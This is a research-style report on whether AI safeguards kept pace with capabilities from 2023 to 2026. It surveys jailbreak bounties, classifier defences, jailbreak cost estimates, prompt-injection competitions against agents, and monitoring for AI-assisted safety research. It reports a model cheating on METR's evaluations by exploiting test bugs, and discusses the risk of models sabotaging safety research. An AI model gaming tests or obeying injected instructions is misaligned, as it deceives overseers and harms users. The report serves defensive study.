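# Have AI safeguards improved as fast as AI capabilities? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

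## What is being compared, and why it matters for AI-assisted safety research

AI safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm involving an AI model, whether a user or the model itself causes it. Examples include training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a weapon and software that monitors an AI agent's actions on a company's servers. Between 2023 and 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) improved quickly on most capability tests. It is harder to establish whether safeguards improved at a comparable rate, because nobody measures them on one common scale and people who claim that safeguards have or haven't kept up often mean different things.

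The answer matters because some AI developers and safety researchers hope to have AI systems do much of the work of making later AI systems safe, such as running experiments, looking for flaws in other models and eventually proposing new safety methods. This plan requires models that are good enough at research to be useful, and people who can oversee them well enough to notice and stop bad work or sabotage. A model might report that a new safety method works when it doesn't, either because it has aims of its own or because it picked up bad habits in training. If the researchers can't detect this, they may build the next model on a false result.

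The window for safe AI-assisted research is the period in which models are capable enough to do useful safety research and existing safeguards can still contain them. Its upper limit is the safeguard ceiling, the highest level of capability at which existing safeguards are still sufficient for a given use. The same model may be below the ceiling as a chat assistant and above it as an agent that edits a laboratory's training code overnight, unsupervised. Better monitoring raises the ceiling, and the window stays open as long as the ceiling stays ahead of capabilities. If the ceiling rises too slowly, the window eventually closes, even if every safeguard improves.

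### How useful models already are for research

Models became useful for some kinds of research well before others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on AI use inside the company, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. These are a developer's estimates about its own staff, and they cover AI research in general, not just safety research.

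A test closer to safety research gave a worse result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is a large part of what safety researchers do. METR's own researchers then scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, they considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way models are trained probably explains part of this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success automatically, and nobody can automatically check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

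It seems that AI can already be used to run and monitor safety experiments, but mostly not yet to decide which experiments are worth running. A plan that needs AI only to run and monitor experiments could start now.

### Four safeguards and where each one counts

Four kinds of safeguard bear on the comparison.

- Jailbreak resistance protects against users who want a model's help in causing harm. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse.
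- Monitoring protects against harmful actions by the model itself. A monitor, often another AI model, reviews an agent's actions or its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts) and flags or blocks misbehaviour.
- Control evaluations protect against misplaced trust in oversight. They test whether the oversight would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it.
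- Security practice protects against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. RAND, an American research organisation, grades such protection on a five-step scale according to the strength of attacker that it can withstand.

Once a developer releases a model to the public, jailbreak resistance matters most, because the developer can't choose the users and some will be hostile. Monitoring also has a somewhat different job in a public release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, run monitors that catch harmful outputs before the user sees them, and sometimes try to detect and ban malicious users.

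Inside a laboratory, the order of importance changes, and monitoring and control evaluations matter most. The users are employees, few of whom want help with a weapon, and they may work with versions that lack the public guardrails. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one for an evaluation before release (METR, 2026). The danger comes more from what the model can reach, since a research agent may have access to code, large amounts of computing power and the training of its successors. Jailbreak resistance is still important for protecting against prompt injection, in which material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, contains hostile instructions.

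Security practice matters in both settings, because a theft can undo the other safeguards. According to AISI, anyone with the weights of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off additional monitors, and the developer can't patch a weakness afterwards. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would be in the same position.

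A large gain in jailbreak resistance is therefore only weak evidence that the window for AI-assisted safety research will stay open, because a model could refuse every harmful request from the public and still be impossible to supervise when it does research.

### The capability record

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks, METR lacks reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead. An AI agent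 then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the probability of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, not the time a model can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human professionals are also new to each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, which someone who already knows the code might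 do faster.

The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves. If a model solves nearly every task, very different horizons fit the results about equally well. METR had this problem in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said the interval was wide because the suite contains few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses than measurements. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, gave the new model's result as roughly 16 hours. That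 is the limit of the suite's reliable range, so "at least 16 hours" is the safer reading.

Cheating by models is a further difficulty because it makes capability measurements depend on oversight, which is one of the safeguards. In June 2026 METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to raise its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using disallowed strategies, so poor oversight would have distorted the capability figure. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

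METR has since extended its suite. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models, with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days, a little over six months, for the whole series of models since GPT-2.

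AISI's tests cover more dangerous abilities. Its December 2025 report applied METR's method to cybersecurity tasks and found that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled roughly every eight months. AISI presented this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so growth may have been faster. AISI also tested skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on eleven such tasks, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and models did worst at the late stages, where a copy has to start running and keep its access. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

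The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds it by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Its points don't correspond to any everyday unit, so the index is mainly useful for comparing models with one another. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* announced a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

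The table gathers these results and adds earlier time horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), in which the journalist Timothy B. Lee listed METR's rounded values for each model.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | about 4 minutes (GPT-4, March) | about 3 hours (GPT-5, August) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February); at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May) | Lee; Faster, Please! |
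| The same, on METR's extended suite | – | – | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra, November) | Faisal |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early in the year) | over 1 hour (mid-year) | – | AISI |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early in the year) | over 60% (summer) | – | AISI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, highest score | – | – | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) | Bogaart and colleagues |

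From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew by a factor of about 240 in a little over three years, doubling about every five months. The growth also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several candidate curves by how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the time horizon and the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

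Critics accept that there has been progress but doubt that these numbers carry over to real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the main weakness of these systems is reliability, which a 50% success threshold doesn't address. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter but has followed a very similar trend, so his objection applies more to what models can do today than to how fast they improve.

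Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that models handle much shorter tasks in real research and that their progress there is slower than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures support his first conclusion. In October its agents failed more than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, while METR estimated from its extended suite that GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks of about a working week. The two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is at least tenfold. The same figures give less support to his claim that progress is slower, since success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

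That gap could make the window narrower than it appears from either number. Safety research requires a good deal of messy work and judgment, and models are weak at both. Some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer system, have a clear test of success, and training works best on tasks of that kind. If this pattern holds, models may become too capable for their safeguards in some respects before they become good at the harder parts of safety research.

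AI assistance may also bring the ceiling closer. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to interpret it. If the estimate is even roughly right, the AI tools that safety researchers hope to use are also shortening the time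 in which they can use them safely.

Developers can respond by putting more people on safety. At OpenAI, the documented working weeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. This increase in effort does not show how much protection the work added.

### Three meanings of "as fast"

Someone who claims that safeguards have improved as fast as capabilities could mean any of these:

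- Absolute improvement: the safeguard works better than it used to. An attack takes longer, or a monitor misses less.
- Proportional improvement: the safeguard and the capability improved by a similar factor over the same period.
- Sufficient protection: the safeguard still provides at least as much protection as the new capability requires.

A hypothetical example shows how these comparisons differ. Suppose that an expert needs one hour to break the safeguards of a developer's older model and ten hours to break those of its successor, and that the time horizon also grew tenfold between the two. The safeguards have improved in absolute terms and have kept pace in proportion. But the older model could only repeat what is in textbooks, so an attacker gained almost nothing and one hour of resistance was enough. The successor can guide a novice through work that used to require a trained specialist,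 and a group that wants this help will spend two hundred hours to get it. Ten hours of resistance won't stop that group, so the public is less safe even though the safeguards take ten times as long to break.

A safeguard can also improve more slowly than capabilities and still be sufficient. If a model becomes far better at proving theorems but no better at anything dangerous, for example, an unchanged safeguard may still be enough.

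If "as fast" means improving by the same factor, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In AISI's self-replication tests, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%, a more than twelvefold increase, while the failure rate fell from over 95% to under 40%, a drop by a factor of about two and a half. A safeguard that improved fivefold would have improved less than capabilities by the first measure and more by the second. Claims that safeguards improved by a larger or smaller factor than capabilities are therefore of little use without a justification for the units.

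Whether the window stays open depends on sufficient protection, because the safeguard ceiling is defined as the point at which protection stops being sufficient. Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to establish. Someone has to judge how much effort an attacker would invest, or how much damage an agent could do before anybody noticed, and reasonable people can differ widely on both. Researchers usually measure safeguards in absolute terms, such as hours of expert attack or the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches. Turning those measurements into a claim about sufficiency requires such a judgment, and a new one is needed whenever models acquire a new dangerous ability.

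## Expert attacks: how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards

The most direct way to measure jailbreak resistance is to ask skilled people to break a model and see how long it takes. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, one technique that gets the model to answer most of the harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why developers worry more about this than about an isolated harmful answer. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many separate steps and can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. An attack that works only occasionally is of little use to them, but one that works almost every time in effect gives them a model without safeguards.

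AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. There is little doubt that experts can break these models if they keep trying, but the amount of work it takes has changed.

### The layers of a misuse defence

If users can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can put several layers of protection between a hostile user and a harmful answer.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to recognise and decline harmful requests. It is fragile because an attacker only has to find a way of asking that the training didn't cover. When Sharma and colleagues tried a set of jailbreaks on a model with only refusal training, it refused 14% of them.

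Developers protect the model with classifiers, which are separate AI models used only to judge whether a text is harmful. An input classifier reads the user's request. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. An attacker now has to get the model to help without either classifier flagging the exchange.

Developers can also look for suspicious behaviour across a whole account and ban the user. Finding a jailbreak in a well-defended model can take thousands of tries, and a ban limits how often someone can try, although it doesn't make any single attack harder. Red-teamers who work with a developer's permission presumably don't risk a ban, so their attack times probably understate how much protection account monitoring and bans add.

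Finally, developers repair the jailbreaks they hear about, and some pay outsiders to report them. Speed matters because a universal jailbreak may take days to find, but anyone who reads about it can reuse it within minutes until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

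### What classifiers add and what they cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its classifiers. Its researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model generates many example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers train the classifiers on these and on translated, reworded and disguised versions. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

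To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success depended on a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

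That early version refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical one, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attack were on the early version, so the paper doesn't show that a single system could do as well against human attackers and still refuse few harmless requests.

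Further testing did find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found four in a system of the older type, taking 27 hours on average. The older design assessed an answer without the request, so it could miss harmful answers that look innocent out of context. The researchers replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the request and the answer together.

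The exchange classifier was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run, and most of the later work went into reducing that compute. In the final system, a simple detector called a linear probe checks every conversation. It adds almost no compute because it reuses numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier.

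The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak got answers to all eight.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
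|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system costs about 1/28 as much as the older one. Developers are more likely to leave a safeguard on, and to extend it to more products, if it costs them almost nothing.

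The evidence on protection is weaker. Serious jailbreaks became nearly four times rarer per attempt, but the final figure rests on a single discovery. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if the attempts were independent. The final system is probably better, but the factor of four could easily be wrong. A system with a zero in the table may still be breakable. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

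The drop in false refusals is also smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the older system in their own comparison had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

Even when an attack gets past the classifiers, it may make the model work in such an awkward way that its answers get worse, which success rates don't measure. Cunningham and colleagues tested this effect with graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32% under two attacks of the kind that the older classifiers were vulnerable to. The loss varied considerably between the two attacks, however, and the researchers expect that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

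### Ten minutes against seven hours

These were a developer's tests of its own defences. The best-known independent comparison comes from AISI, which attacked two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system, because a publicly known technique still worked, and more than 7 hours on the newer one, where the expert had to invent a new technique. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

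Seven hours is 420 minutes, so the required effort grew by a factor of at least 42 in six months. In that time, a capability that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2^(6/8)), and one that doubles every four months by about 2.8 (2^(6/4)). Taken at face value, the safeguard improved 15 to 25 times as much as the capability.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that safeguards are ahead.

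The comparison involves only two systems, and systems released at about the same time differ greatly in how long they take to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies said that some of the latest models took the team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If the newer system in the comparison had been one of the 30-minute models, the improvement would have been threefold, roughly what a capability that doubles every four months would have gained over the same period. AISI also hasn't named the two systems. If they come from different developers, part of the factor of 42 reflects a difference between companies rather than progress over time.

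Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended domains. Davies described a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Its safeguards outside biology were about as easy to break as the biological safeguards on AISI's older system.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". Much of the increase here came about because an expert could look up an attack on the older system but had to invent one for the newer. A developer gets a large jump like this when it blocks the publicly known techniques, and can't expect another 42-fold increase six months later. If someone publishes the new technique before the developer fixes the weakness, the attack time falls back to minutes. The ratio between the two growth rates also depends on the choice of units.

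Most importantly, people now need more protection. In AISI's studies, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Models' cyber abilities have also grown since then. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its usual safeguards, broke through a simulated company network in just over five hours with no human help. AISI had spent five months building the network. A jailbreak that unlocks such a model is worth far more to an attacker than one that unlocked a model from 2024. Seven hours is one working day for one expert, which seems unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

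The comparison shows that a developer can make its model much harder to break within months if it puts in the effort. Davies attributes the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and says greater capability by itself has done little for robustness. He also says his team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved, and he expects that to continue wherever there are determined attackers.

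### The price of a jailbreak in 2026

AISI's comparison covers models released up to October 2025. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tested newer models in June and July 2026. It ran the same attacks on leading models from four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They built 1,000 attacks by combining these techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500. They tried the attacks on up to 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A cheap first screening removed the attacks that clearly didn't work. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain,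 and estimated how much an attacker would spend, on average, to find one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
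| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, as were nearly half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker interested only in cyber requests could find a universal Grok jailbreak for $24. F5, which sells security products, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026).

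None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded against either of the two strongest models, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, so each model could still have about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of finding one by this method, and a better method might cost less.

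Timm and colleagues also left out the attacks that work best on strong defences. These attacks adapt to what the model does, and the researchers considered them too expensive to run at this scale. They tested only closed models, and only in ordinary chat, not as agents that use tools. FAR.AI had also helped Anthropic test earlier versions of its classifiers, so Anthropic may have had some practice defending against attacks of this type.

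For the weaker models, the counts are probably too low. AI graders judged the answers, and the researchers checked 600 of the judgments by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they had missed successes evenly across all biology attacks, even a jailbreak that worked every time would have scored only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses must have been uneven, because the study recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But a model with no recorded biology jailbreaks may well have some.

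The leaderboard provides little evidence of change over time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the test is too easy to measure any progress by Anthropic or OpenAI. Grok is the only model family for which Timm and colleagues compared two versions that both had universal jailbreaks. Under the expert's attacks, the number in biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in the newer version overall. At least one leading developer's new model was therefore better protected in biology but not in general.

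This unevenness arises partly because developers choose where to focus their effort. AISI notes that a classifier may cover only one category of harm, and that companies don't put their strongest safeguards on every system. Some categories are also easier to guard. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, but a security engineer fixing a network weakness may ask much the same questions as an attacker, so a strict cyber filter would turn away many honest users. AISI even found malicious requests that some models answered without a jailbreak.

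Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks should reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose attacks that other developers' products already withstand, so a model that fails lacks protection the industry knows how to provide. Passing doesn't show that a model's protection is sufficient, because the model may still be easy to break in other ways. Measured against the standard, two of the four developers had fallen well short of protection that was already available.

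Results like these remain hard to combine because AISI reports hours, Anthropic reports jailbreaks per thousand attempts and FAR.AI reports dollars, and nobody can convert one into another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The capability score counts most and measures what an attacker gains beyond tools already available.

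This scale is a better guide than attack time to whether safeguards protect enough, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets a low score however easy it is to find. But that baseline rises as tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score three one year and zero a few years later without any change in the safeguards. Anyone using the scale to track progress would have to correct for that. The Forum was taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

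### Open-weight models and the adaptation buffer

An attacker who can't break one model can try another, so strong safeguards at two companies protect the public only to the extent that other models are less capable or equally well defended. Open-weight models are the hardest to keep from attackers, because anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards and has no account that could be banned. AISI's experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as they broke poorly defended closed ones.

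FAR.AI's own work shows that a jailbroken open-weight model can be of practical use. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the harmful requests for their test and sample answers to grade against. They also had other open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

Developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing certain material from its training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. If it works, an attacker could not get the knowledge just by removing the model's refusals, and would have to teach it the missing material. It would probably work better for specialised biology than for cyberattacks, since a model that can write and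 debug software well already has much of what an attacker needs.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute's trends report, drawing on outside data, put the gap at four to eight months. In a later test of cyber abilities, the institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

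This delay makes safeguards on closed models useful even though they can't prevent misuse permanently. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. In that time, for example, software companies can fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, and governments can tighten controls on dangerous materials. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly, so more developers can reach that level, and it becomes harder to ensure that they all protect their models.

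The open-weight lag limits how long a closed model's safeguards can delay attackers. Even if nobody broke them, an attacker interested in cyberattacks could wait four to seven months after the model's release and then download something comparable. Beyond a certain point, making a closed model harder to jailbreak adds nothing to the buffer. Developers can give defenders more time by warning them, or giving them access to the model, before its release. The buffer can also be much shorter than the lag, because an attacker doesn't have to wait if another company already sells a similarly capable model that anyone can break for $58.

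## The same attacks run on many models: does robustness rise with capability?

The time experts take to break a model's safeguards, such as AISI's ten minutes and seven hours, depends on who attacks and how hard they try, so it is a poor way to compare many models. Researchers can compare models more fairly by running the same set of attacks on models of different ages and abilities, or by having the same crowd attack them all in one open competition. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the safeguards should prevent.

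A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated. Attackers move on to new techniques, and a developer can train its next model on the old ones, which raises the model's score even if a slightly different attack still works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that newer attacks tailored to a defence easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Outdated attacks are less of a problem in competitions, where participants invent new ones. But the participants, scenarios and rules differ between competitions, so their attack success rates aren't comparable.

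### Nearly 2,000 attackers and 22 models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, and AISI ran a competition of this kind in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models from eight developers, for a share of $171,800 in prize money. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, each with tools and rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that must not show one patient's records to another. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

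Over 60,000 attacks succeeded, and participants got every model to misbehave in every way the competition targeted. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and prompt injections in 27.1%. (These rates count sessions, not attempts, so they are higher than 60,000 out of 1.8 million.) The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for prompt injections. The scenarios differed between the two kinds of attack, which may explain part of the gap. An agent also needs information from emails and web pages to do its job, so it can't treat everything it reads as suspect.

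The researchers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after a single attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten.

### One attempt and many attempts

Dziemian and colleagues ran a follow-up competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 newer models. It covered only prompt injection, and in nearly all scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried it out and gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

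Attackers can often try again, so even a 0.5% success rate leaves a model vulnerable. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is 5% after ten attempts, 39% after a hundred and over 99% after a thousand. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 59% after ten. An attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, which is about 17 times as many as the eight or so needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

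Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker's chances depend heavily on the task. No attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios. Even so, successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

The 24 unbroken scenarios suggest progress since the earlier competition, in which every model failed on every kind of target, but the two competitions are hard to compare. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an average of about 80,000 per model in the earlier competition, and the scenarios and rules were different.

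Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may get only one try at each agent that reads it, so the single-attempt rate is a reasonable guide. Someone targeting a particular company can keep trying until an attack works or somebody notices. Attackers in the competition also had unusual advantages, such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

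### What an R² of 0.097 means

AISI used data from the 2025 competition to check whether more capable models were harder to attack. It compared each model's average attack success rate with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097.

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted from another with a straight line. Science scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Using them to predict a model's attack success rate would typically reduce the error by only about 5% compared with guessing the average for every model.

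GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't proportionally more robust. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but very different attack success rates.

Two later datasets showed correlations of almost the same size. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 in size, and Dziemian and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found −0.28 with a different capability benchmark and a different set of injections. These negative correlations mean that attacks succeeded somewhat less often on more capable models. Since all three results point the same way, there is probably a slight tendency for more capable models to be more robust.

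None of these studies measures the strength of the link between capability and robustness precisely. If AISI's comparison covers the 19 models from the rerun, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.7. That range rules out a very close link, but not a moderate one.

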